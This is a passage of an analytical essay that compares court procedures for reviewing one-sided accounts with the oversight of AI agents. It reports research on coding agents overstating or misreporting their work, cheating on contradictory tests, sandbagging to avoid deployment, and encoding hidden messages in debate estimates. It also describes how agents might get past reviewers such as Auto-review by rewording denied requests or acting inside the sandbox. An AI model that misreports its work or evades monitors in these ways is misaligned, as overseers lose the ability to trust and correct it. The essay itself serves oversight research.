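The argument is weaker for flaws that are hard to explain. Suppose a judge would spot a subtle flaw in a research plan 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of the flaw and mark that explanation as inaccurate 5% of the time. The model would then earn the confession reward 99% of the time if it stayed silent and 95% of the time if it admitted the flaw. Admitting the flaw no longer puts the reward for the answer at risk, but the model still does slightly better by saying nothing. Confession training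 is therefore likely to work best on crude cheating and worst on hard-to-explain flaws, which are the ones a judge most needs an opponent to find.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee whose every decision is checked by an infallible video review. If the review rewarded correct decisions, the referee would do best by calling what he believed he saw. Reviewers who make mistakes can reward dishonesty, although honesty may still be the best policy if their mistakes are random. A judge who consistently overlooks subtle flaws makes systematic mistakes, which could reward a model for leaving those flaws unreported. A developer could plant some subtle flaws and reward the model for reporting them, but would have to hope that the model also reports flaws nobody planted.

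Even with separate rewards, the same model does the work and reports on it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer. Training the reporter then can't change the answer, whereas confession training adjusts the weights that produce it.

Sometimes a plain instruction is enough to stop models from cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* gave seven models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, and five of them often cheated by making that test pass. The researchers then told the models to follow the specification, leave the bad test failing and explain the conflict, and added that reporting it was an acceptable outcome. With these instructions, none of the models cheated in 280 attempts. The experiment can't separate the effect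 of permission to report a failure from the effect of being told what to do.

### What acts as a sanction

Under OpenAI's design, a model caught hiding a flaw loses only the reward for its confession and keeps whatever its answer earned. This makes it safe to admit flaws, but it omits the English rule that an applicant can lose an order for concealing facts, even if it could have won that order honestly.

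A developer could restore part of that rule by withholding the answer's reward only when someone independently finds a known flaw that the confession left out. Concealing a flaw would then be risky, but a model that cheated and admitted it would still receive full reward, so the developer would need some other way to discourage cheating. The obvious way, penalising the cheating that confessions reveal, would bring back the motive to conceal it. OpenAI describes confessions as a tool for exposing bad behaviour, not for preventing it.

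Lawyers must refuse a client's instruction to mislead the court, but AI models don't always refuse equivalent requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than its recent models, at least in some circumstances, to follow system prompts to assert claims it knew to be false. A company deploying a model could therefore make it less candid with an instruction the user never sees.

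### How often coding agents report their own failures

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files and say how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only about a fifth. Claude Opus 5 did best, but 59% of its incomplete reviews were still misleading.

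After seeing its model o3 make false claims about its own actions, OpenAI added impossible tasks to training and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, but they were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The next generation seems to mislead less often. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to mention a broken search tool ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the ratios may differ in ordinary use.

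The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026), which compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports, and three or more in 13%.

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Many of these agents had done real work. One passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed its changes to a branch that the pull request didn't use. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version.

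Agents look much more honest on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations a small repository and a one-line instruction. In 12 runs each, most configurations never took a shortcut while reporting the job as done, and the worst did so twice. Smyth and colleagues likewise found that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims. A developer who measures honesty on short tasks may therefore overestimate it on long ones, where finishing the job takes more work but falsely claiming to have finished it doesn't.

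Reports that admit a shortfall seem more reliable than reports that claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a judge with limited time should check the claims of success.

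### What the model knows

A model can disclose only the flaws it knows about. Suppose it knows of an existing flaw with probability *k* and reports a known flaw with probability *d*. If flaws reach the judge in no other way, the detection probability is

*s* = *kd*.

With *k* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.75, *s* is 0.45. Out of 200 flawed outputs, the model would report 90, conceal 30 and fail to notice the flaw in the other 80. Perfect honesty would raise *s* only to 0.6, because honesty training doesn't help the model report flaws it hasn't noticed.

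In OpenAI's tests, almost all the missing confessions involved flaws the model hadn't noticed or instructions it had found ambiguous. That is encouraging about the model's honesty, but it also means further honesty training would have prevented few of them.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* allows separate estimates of *k* and *d* for deliberate cheating. Two AI judges read the agents' reasoning and final reports in 467 cases where an agent had made the bad test pass.

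| Model | Cases of cheating | Recognised the conflict | Explained it clearly | Disclosed it at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 36% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 29% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 0% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| All five | 467 | 97% | 30% | 55% |

Here *k* was close to 1, as one would expect, since an agent can hardly rewrite its code to fit a bad test without noticing the conflict. Nearly all the variation was in *d*. Overall, *s* was about 0.30 counting only clear explanations and 0.55 counting partial ones as well. Two Claude models in the same experiment never cheated and reported the bad test in 238 of 240 attempts.

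For honest mistakes, *k* matters more. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files they asked agents to review. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 2% of the time when they hadn't. Although an agent can't report a defect in a file it never opened, it can report that it didn't open the file, so the judge knows where to look. English courts expect applicants to disclose what proper inquiries would have revealed, and the nearest practical equivalent for an AI agent is probably a list of what it didn't check.

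Asking for a report can also increase *k* by prompting the model to recheck its work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that had happened, the agent listed the files and found 10. Asking for a confession might prompt the same check even if no user questions the number.

### Who decides what is material

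A judge decides which facts are material in court, but in a confession the model itself lists the instructions it should have followed, and the grader can only check whether the list is missing anything. A fact can matter a great deal even when the model has broken no instruction. For example, the model may doubt that the user's plan makes sense. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer honestly about everything on the list and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

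Barak and colleagues also describe a test in which a model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After confession training, fewer of its confessions on this test counted as complete. In most of the incomplete ones, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold. They call these cases borderline, but the omitted reason is arguably the most important fact, because it distinguishes a model that can't do the task from one that is hiding its ability.

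A model's reasoning before it answers can reveal such motives, so developers can compare that reasoning with the confession. This check may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

Agents can also disclose a fact in words that hide its importance. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, agents sometimes described their special treatment of the bad test as a "compatibility value" or a "calibration expectation" without saying that it broke the specification. In other cases, GPT-5.6 changed its code to pass the bad test and accurately reported that all five tests passed.

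### How true statements can mislead

A grader that penalises false statements can't catch a report that misleads through its choice of true ones. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that this problem can persist even with an honest opponent. In its example, a debater has to establish that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance. Many sets of true evidence would prove the bridge unsafe, so the debater can choose one that points towards maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also comes away with an impression about maintenance that nobody tested.

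The mathematical model uses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the opponent can challenge any of the AI's probability estimates. The AI encodes a hidden message by shifting every estimate slightly up or down. Each shift is too small to challenge, and the verdict hardly changes, but over many rounds the pattern becomes clear enough to read.

Holland and colleagues address the problem by letting the opponent also challenge the average error over a run of estimates. Suppose the limit for a single estimate is 5 percentage points. Over 100 estimates, random errors largely cancel out, so the limit for the average can be half a point. An AI that shifts every estimate by 2 points in the same direction passes the original check but fails the new one. The new check is more work for the judge, who must examine the whole run.

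This theoretical result measures how much the judge could learn about the hidden message, which might be true, so it doesn't show that judges would believe something false. But a developer could apply the same idea to self-reports by comparing many of them with the agents' logs. If a single report mentions a passed test and leaves out a failed one, the omission might be an oversight. If an agent mentions 95% of its passes and 40% of its failures over hundreds of reports, its selection is biased even if every sentence is true.

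### When caveats bury the fact that matters

The simplest way for a model to avoid concealing flaws is to report every one it knows about, but the reviewer may not read the whole list. Suppose the model lists 20 caveats and the reviewer reads five at random. With *k* = 0.6, the chance that a flaw reaches the reviewer is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If the model reported only 75% of known flaws, in a list short enough to read in full, the chance would triple to 0.45.

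False admissions make a model's list of reported flaws longer and less credible. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four such traits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of these admissions may be partly true, since most models occasionally invent a citation. If one output in five was flawed, and a model confessed to 45% of the flawed outputs and 20% of the sound ones, 64% of its confessions would be false. If it confessed to only 2.5% of the sound ones, 18% would be false.

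OpenAI's format deals with part of the problem by asking for a verdict on each instruction, so a reader can go straight to the failures. This works only if the model records a flaw as a failure, not as a doubt. Barak and colleagues found that after training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to report a failed instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. However, a trivial failure, such as a sentence with 13 words, still looks much like a serious one.

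Another remedy is to have a second AI read everything and pass on only what conflicts with the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector of this kind with GPT-6 Astra, using the types of false claim they had found in real sessions. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in a sample of reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The detector doesn't depend on the agent's candour, but like the FBI's Woods procedures, it checks only what the report asserts, so it can't flag a skipped file that the agent never mentions.

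## A judge who investigates instead of only listening

The inquisitorial approach to a missing opponent is to have the judge ask questions, order evidence and test the account. A judge with these powers could look up which files an agent never opened, and read them, even if the agent's report leaves them out.

The judge also takes on the opponent's work. In the debate protocols, an opponent has to redo nearly the whole computation to find one wrong step, and a judge without an opponent must either do the same or leave part of the account untested. Judges in some courts have barely used their power to investigate, and those in others have used it mainly to confirm what they already believed.

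### Warrants approved in three minutes

To get a search warrant, a police officer submits a sworn statement, called an affidavit, to a judge. The judge decides whether it provides a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime, and can refuse the warrant or narrow the search.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) is the largest study of how judges review warrant applications. It covers 33,465 applications that police filed through Utah's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020, with timestamps for when a judge opened and decided each one. Judges approved over 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less, which is time to read about 250 words at an ordinary speed.

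After allowing for length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved. They also read a random sample of approved warrants and found some that were unconstitutionally vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors that the judge had missed.

Electronic filing didn't create the problem. In a 1985 study, Richard Van Duizend and others observed 84 warrant proceedings, which took a median of two minutes and 12 seconds. The number of warrants doesn't fully explain the problem either. Nearly 120 judges shared the Utah applications, an average of about two a week each, though judges had to fit them around other work and the load was probably uneven.

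In the judges' defense, affidavits are often short and the legal standard is low, so a quick look may be enough for a simple case. Some applications went through several revisions. Approval rates also differed between judges in the same district, in some cases by 15 or 20 percentage points, so not all of them signed everything. The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study had inaccuracies and problems with its methods. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, takes the opposite view and considers the same shortcomings likely elsewhere in the United States.

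A careless approval is also hard to undo, because American courts can admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the officers relied on it in good faith. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported a proposal to make Utah judges explain in writing why they approved each warrant. This might slow human judges down, but an AI judge can produce a plausible paragraph of reasons in seconds. A written reason is evidence that the judge read the application only if it mentions facts specific to the case.

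### Benefits judges who must look for both sides

The judges who hear US disability claims have a more active role. In Sims v. Apfel (2000), a plurality of the Supreme Court described these hearings as inquisitorial and said the judge must investigate the facts and develop the arguments both for and against granting benefits. The judge can question the claimant, call medical experts and order an examination at the government's expense. In Richardson v. Perales (1971), the Court had already rejected a claimant's argument that one official can't fairly be advocate, investigator and judge at once.

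The economic argument against a single investigator doesn't fully apply here. It concerns someone whose pay depends on the decision, whereas a benefits judge earns the same salary either way. The harder problem is knowing what to look for. The judge in the North Carolina example had no reason to suspect that the doctor's letter existed.

However, a judge can ask routine questions without first noticing that something is wrong. She could ask every claimant whether any doctor had given an opinion on their ability to work. A developer could have an AI judge ask every coding agent which tests failed and which files it didn't open, and compare the answers with the log. Routine questions will still miss unusual problems.

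### Reading the file before the trial

Damaska explains that before continental judges question witnesses, they study a file summarising what each witness knows. In Germany, the file comes from the criminal investigation, so the judge reads the case against the defendant before the trial begins.

*Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes* (Barton, 1993) describes experiments at the University of Mannheim on how reading the case file first affects verdicts. In one, Bernd Schünemann gave some of his 45 participants an incriminating file and the others an ambiguous one. Everyone then read the same ambiguous trial record. Those who had read the incriminating file convicted more often and felt more certain of their verdicts.

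In another experiment, 35 judges and prosecutors worked through a simulated trial in which a defence witness appeared near the end. Those who had received the investigation file a few days earlier convicted significantly more often than those who hadn't. They also remembered the witness's evidence less well and attributed statements to him that he never made.

Evidence favouring the defendant may even backfire. In a third experiment, 34 legal trainees all read the file, and some then heard a surprise witness accuse the prosecution witnesses of lying. Of those who heard him, 80% convicted, compared with 68% of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference is only two people and may be chance. But those who heard him also rated the main prosecution witnesses as significantly more credible.

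The experiments were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Barton adds that they all used ambiguous evidence, and strong physical evidence would probably leave less room for bias. In larger German courts, most members who vote on the verdict haven't read the file anyway.

*Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions* (Schunemann and Bandilla, 1989) suggests that the best arrangement is a judge who actively runs the trial but knows nothing about the case beforehand. Neither the German nor the American system works this way, and such a judge would hardly know what to ask.

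Developers can avoid this dilemma more easily than courts, because they can run the same model twice. One copy could read the agent's account and write the questions, and a second copy that never sees the account could read the answers and decide. The first copy's beliefs could still influence which questions it writes, and the choice of questions caused much of the harm in the Outreau affair.

### An investigation that confirmed itself

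In serious French criminal cases, an investigating judge directs the investigation and must look for evidence both for and against the suspect. The Outreau affair, named after a town in northern France, began with real sexual abuse of children, for which a court convicted four adults. Courts acquitted another 13 people in 2004 and 2005. By then, 12 of them had spent a combined total of nearly 26 years in detention, and one other suspect had died in prison.

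The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2006) presents the findings of a parliamentary inquiry that heard 221 people. It calls the investigation it examined *univoque*, meaning that it ran in only one direction, which is usually called tunnel vision in English.

The investigating judge, Fabrice Burgaud, was in his first post. He had almost no physical evidence and relied on the accusers' statements. In 14 of the 17 confrontations, he brought a suspect face to face with several accusers at once. He had the main accuser confirm her story first, then asked two others, who mostly agreed with her. He typically ended by asking the suspect how three people in separate prisons could tell the same story without colluding. But they had just heard one another tell it, and some had been able to read the case file.

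Separate confrontations would have required nearly 50 meetings and kept people in detention longer, so there was some reason to group them. But defence lawyers repeatedly asked for separate ones, and Burgaud and his successor always refused.

Evidence in the suspects' favour had little effect on the case. One man had a large cyst that deformed his face until an operation in October 1998. None of his accusers remembered the cyst, although the main one described the clothes he had supposedly worn in 1996. After his lawyer raised this, Burgaud asked the main accuser to confirm a timeline that placed the alleged 1998 abuse after the operation, and she did. Another man had an alibi for the only precise date in the accusations against him. His lawyer had to ask for the alibi to be checked, and although the check confirmed it, the man still went to trial.

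The wording of a question could also determine the answer. Burgaud asked a psychologist whether confronting a suspect would increase a child's trauma, and she said each time that it would. A psychiatrist told the inquiry that a neutral judge would have asked whether the child's condition was compatible with a confrontation. AI judges may have the same problem. If a developer asks one to confirm that a program works, it may choose tests that the program will probably pass, so it is safer to ask for an input that makes the program fail.

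In the Outreau case, defence lawyers, a police commander and another judge all raised doubts with Burgaud. But he controlled the investigation, so they could only ask him to look further, and he could refuse.

Later reviewers depended on the file he had built. A separate judge ruled on release requests using only the papers, since the law gave that judge no way to meet the detainee. An appeal court panel then upheld 60 of 67 detention decisions about seven of the suspects. The inquiry called this habit of following the previous judge *suivisme judiciaire*, and found that prosecutors and judges had even copied text from one another. The case collapsed only at trial, when two of the guilty adults withdrew their accusations.

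Parliament investigated Outreau because the case had gone badly wrong, so it can't show how often investigating judges fail. But any reviewer who sees only what an investigator collected faces the same difficulty as in Outreau. Adding more such reviewers may achieve little, just as adding copies of one AI reviewer does.

The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2006) records that the government presented bills to group investigating judges in shared centres, so that they would be less isolated, and to film questioning. Chossy, a member of the inquiry, later complained in *Question écrite n° 56777* that its proposals had come to nothing. After a wrongful conviction of their own, the Dutch instead appointed people to contradict investigators.

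### A reviewing model at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review is closer to a judge reading warrant applications than to an investigating judge, because it rules on one request at a time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Before Auto-review, it had to wait for the user's permission to do anything else, such as contact a website, unless the user had turned the restrictions off or approved that type of command in advance.

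With Auto-review, a separate agent approves or denies these requests based on what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects. OpenAI separated the two roles because training pushes the working agent to finish its task, which could lead it to treat approval as an obstacle to get around.

In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

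Utah's police officers also often succeeded after a first refusal. Judges initially turned down or returned up to 7% of applications, but eventually approved about 70% of those. Trying again is reasonable if the applicant adds missing facts or, like Codex, finds a safer method, but dangerous if the applicant only rewords the request. If a reviewer denies a dangerous request 90% of the time and judges each new wording independently, the request has a 27% chance of getting through within three attempts. OpenAI reduces this risk by automatically stopping a session after repeated denials.

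Ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions to test a reviewer well, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as sending data the user hadn't meant to share, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It also denied 99.3% of actions in three categories of prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker takes control of the agent. The rate fell to 90.2% when they included other categories, such as destructive deletions, but they considered most of the misses in those categories not serious enough to block.

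These rates are far higher than the 13.6% rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught a planted dangerous command, though the cases were different. It probably helps that the reviewer has a narrow job and doesn't get tired. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning, and stronger models did better in OpenAI's tests.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also isn't meant to stop a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do the harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. If 80% of harmful actions required permission to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer caught 90.3% of those, the overall detection probability *s* would be about 0.72. But *s* could be close to zero for security holes in the code that Codex writes, because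 Codex can write code without asking for permission.

### What a 99% approval rate leaves open

Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and Utah's judges eventually approved 98%. We can't judge from these rates alone whether the review was careful, because they depend on both how many bad requests arrive and how many the reviewer catches. The three imaginary reviewers below each receive 10,000 requests and approve 99% of them.

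| Reviewer | Bad requests received | Bad requests denied | Good requests denied | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Denies 1% at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Careless, with more bad requests | 500 | 50 | 50 | 450 |

Careful review can even raise the approval rate, because police officers who know that a judge will question them may drop weak applications before filing them.

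Adding known bad requests to the real ones, as in the planted-error tests, measures *s* directly. Adding harmless requests that look alarming can measure false alarms. OpenAI's synthetic cases measure *s*, although real dangerous actions may be easier or harder to recognise. Planting requests would be awkward in a court, because someone would have to swear to a false affidavit.

If a human judge spends only 30 seconds on a ten-page affidavit, we know the judge didn't read it all, but having it open for an hour doesn't prove the judge read it carefully. Time is a poor measure for an AI judge, which can read ten pages almost instantly. A record of which files it opened and which tests it ran would be more useful.

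Reversals show only the mistakes that somebody later found. A low reversal rate is therefore reassuring only if the second reviewer examines the evidence afresh. The appeal panel in the Outreau affair apparently seldom did. OpenAI tracks how often users override Auto-review, but users are more likely to notice a denial that blocks their work than a harmful action the reviewer approved, so overrides are probably better evidence of false alarms than of misses.

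To find bad outputs that the reviewer missed, a developer can have someone recheck a random sample of approvals without seeing the reviewer's reasons. If a reliable recheck of 300 approvals finds nothing wrong, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approvals are bad. Even that rate may be too high if one bad action could wipe a database.

### Judges that run code and check records

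An AI judge with tools can test some claims instead of estimating whether they are true. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a judge invented counterexamples that it could have discovered were wrong if it had been able to run the code.

However, the judge has to choose the tests. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model supplied its own test function, so a judge that ran only the model's tests would have accepted the cheating.

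Access to records isn't always enough either, because the judge may not know what to look for. Yang and colleagues' detector caught far more unfaithful claims when the researchers told it which types to expect. Benefits judges have the same problem, and a developer can reduce it with little effort by providing a list of past failures.

Tools also create risks. A judge that opens files and web pages reads more text that the author or an attacker may have written to mislead it. A judge given a critic's opinion may summarise it instead of running a test, as some weaker models did in the debate experiments. A developer could require the judge to run at least one test itself and attach the output before accepting a program.

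No such test can establish whether a research plan is sensible or a new feature is worth the complexity it adds. A judge can still consult sources on these questions, but the evidence will often be ambiguous. Ambiguous evidence was the condition in which people's first impressions affected their verdicts in the Mannheim experiments.

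## Appointing an opponent

Investigators who settle early on a theory tend to find evidence that supports it, so some institutions appoint another person to argue against them. This opponent may change very little if they can't see the evidence, depend on the people they criticise, can't talk to the absent party, can't appeal, or have no reason to win.

### Outside advisers at the US surveillance court

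The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears FISA applications, can appoint an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), an outsider who advises it on a case. The U.S. Code requires it to do so when it thinks an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. It may also appoint one in any other case. The court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people, including two lawyers who joined in February 2026.

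Appointments are rare. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven in 2024, when the court received 352 applications. Even if each appointment concerned a different application, 98% had no amicus. The true share is probably higher, because the office counts two appointments in the same case separately.

The judges did make changes without outside help, modifying 69 of the proposed orders and partly denying another 15, together about 24% of the total. They denied none completely. Typical modifications include a shorter time limit or a new reporting requirement. The judges evidently read the applications, but these figures don't show whether anybody tested the facts.

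An amicus may address only the issues the court identifies and sees only the material the court considers relevant. For example, an exhibit to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016) listed what one amicus could see. The government can also withhold privileged information. This arrangement works for problems the judge has already noticed, which are the ones a judge needs the least help with.

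An amicus has no client to consult, because the target must not find out about the surveillance. The amicus also has no right of appeal. The government can take a denied application to the court of review, but when an application is approved, a legal question reaches that court only if the court that approved it chooses to send it there.

The amicus rules would have done little about the Carter Page applications, where the main problem was missing facts, not novel law. Congress has since required a review of the facts in every application for electronic surveillance of an American. One or more attorneys designated by the presiding judge must give the judge a written analysis of the evidence and any material weaknesses, and they can recommend that the court deny the application or ask the government for more information. This is an improvement because it doesn't depend on a judge noticing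 a problem first. But the attorneys start from the application, so they may have no way of knowing about a fact that the FBI left out.

In April 2024, Congress also told the court to appoint amici when it reviews the rules for Section 702, a programme that collects foreigners' communications without a separate order for each target. The court can decline if an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, reports that amici took part in the 2025 review.

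That requirement may soon no longer apply to anything. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but existing orders stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reported on November 20 that surveillance could continue until March 17, 2027, and that senior Democrats were pushing for renewal. The lapse did not repeal the rules on amici and attorneys in individual cases, which are in a different part of the law.

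### British advocates who can't ask their client

The UK's special advocates are security-cleared barristers who represent a person's interests in hearings that the person and their ordinary lawyers can't attend. Parliament created the role in 1997 for deportation cases that rest on secret intelligence, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised the earlier procedure in Chahal v United Kingdom. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended secret hearings and special advocates to ordinary civil claims.

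A special advocate is in a much stronger position than an amicus in most respects. The advocate sees the secret case, can cross-examine the government's witnesses and can argue that the affected person should receive more of the evidence. That person can usually appeal, and the advocate can argue the secret part of the appeal.

The weakness is that the advocate can talk freely with the person only before reading the secret material. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case, and the government learns of the request and can object. The person may still write to the advocate, who can do little more than acknowledge the letter.

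Suppose an informant claims that a man attended a meeting on March 4. The man was in hospital that day and could prove it, but he doesn't know that the date matters. The advocate knows the date and could use his alibi to defeat the allegation, but the rules forbid asking him where he was.

In Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (2009), the House of Lords partly addressed this problem for people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. It ruled that they must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. The amount required depends on the case, and a summary such as "you met extremists in the spring" might not have prompted the man in the example to mention the hospital.

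For an AI output, the absent party is often a future user or a member of the public whom nobody can identify. A critic can't consult that person either, though usually not because of secrecy. A developer could tell the critic whom the output might affect, or share past complaints from similar people. This would help the critic find foreseeable harms, but probably not facts that only one particular person knows.

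### Government representatives in disability hearings

In 1982, the Social Security Administration began an experiment that added a government representative to disability hearings at five offices when the claimant also had a representative. The agency hoped for better decisions and less delay.

Claimants' advocates objected that the representatives made an informal hearing adversarial. In Salling v. Bowen (1986), a federal court in Virginia ordered the agency to stop the project. The agency abandoned it the following year without having shown that the representatives made decisions more accurate.

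These representatives had what amici and special advocates lack, but they weren't independent. They worked for the agency that would pay the benefits and also employed the judge. The judge may find it harder to reject the agency's arguments than the claimant's. A representative also might not have found a letter like the doctor's in the North Carolina ethics opinion.

| | Surveillance court amicus | UK special advocate | Social Security representative |
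|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | What the court considers relevant | The secret case against the person | The claimant's file |
| Independence | Outsider whom the court picks | Barrister whom a government law officer appoints | Agency employee |
| Contact with the absent party | None | Very little after reading the secret evidence | Worked for it |
| Appeal | Only if the court refers a question | The person can usually appeal | The agency could already review decisions itself |
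| Reason to win | Professional commitment | Duty to protect the person's interests | Employer pays the benefits |

### Dissent on assignment

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a proposal. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official argued against candidates for sainthood until a 1983 reform greatly reduced the role.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people playing devil's advocate with people who really disagreed with their group. Sincere dissenters prompted the rest of the group to produce more and better ideas than any of three versions of the devil's advocate did. *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, which Nemeth published with other colleagues the same year, found signs that a devil's advocate could backfire by prompting people to think of more reasons for their original view.

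One explanation is that sincere dissenters take a social risk, which suggests to listeners that they have a reason to object. Everyone knows that a devil's advocate would have objected to any proposal, so the objection carries little information, like those of the critic who objects equally often to sound and flawed work.

However, these experiments measured people's thinking, not whether the group found a hidden error. Assigned dissent can be better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought consensus. Sincerity should matter less when the objection is easy to check. A failing test is equally good evidence whether or not the critic who ran it believed the objection. Sincerity matters more for questions such as whether a research plan is sensible, where the listener has to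 decide how seriously to take the critic.

The Dutch police and prosecution service tried assigned dissent in real investigations. After a ten-year-old girl was murdered in a Schiedam park in 2000, a court convicted an innocent man. Another man later confessed, and an official inquiry criticised the investigation. The reforms that followed included *tegenspraak* (organised contradiction), in which someone outside the investigating team reviews its reasoning in major cases.

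Salet and Terpstra (2014), in *Critical Review in Criminal Investigation*, evaluated the practice and found that it contributed less than its designers had hoped. The reviews were limited by practical constraints and by a police culture in which officers find it awkward to criticise colleagues. A Dutch reviewer also has no client and no case to win, so a reviewer who lets a weak theory pass usually faces no consequences.

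### Critics that share the author's mistakes

A developer can fairly easily give an AI critic several of these advantages. The developer can let the critic read the author's full log, question the author and refer disputes to a human, and can reward it in training for valid objections. Independence is harder to provide, because the critic may be the same model as the author or may have learned from much of the same data.

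*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers. Choosing a critic from a rival company therefore probably helps, but less than one might expect.

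*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) offers another way to estimate the overlap. It had 16 small models judge whether answers were correct, and the best was right 89.55% of the time. If three judges about that accurate made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. Voting actually improved accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. The judges could see a reference answer, so some of their shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions or faulty marking, which would also mislead an independent judge. Still, the result suggests that three approvals are not equivalent to three separate checks.

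Assigning the critic a different personality may not help either. Laddha and colleagues gave their top judges six different roles, including a strict one and one focused on safety, and accuracy varied by at most 0.55%. They present this as evidence of robustness, which is desirable in a judge, but it also suggests that changing the prompt is less likely to turn one model into several independent critics. Each role may have gotten different answers wrong without much change in average accuracy, but a role can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

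Critics can also lose whatever independence they had by talking to one another. Laddha and colleagues had three judges reach verdicts separately, then criticise each other's reasoning and revise for up to five rounds. This lowered accuracy in every setup they tested, including those that mixed different models. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) offers a likely reason. Models in a discussion often abandoned correct answers for incorrect ones, and tended to agree with flawed reasoning rather than challenge it. A developer can reduce this deference by recording each critic's verdict before it sees the others'.

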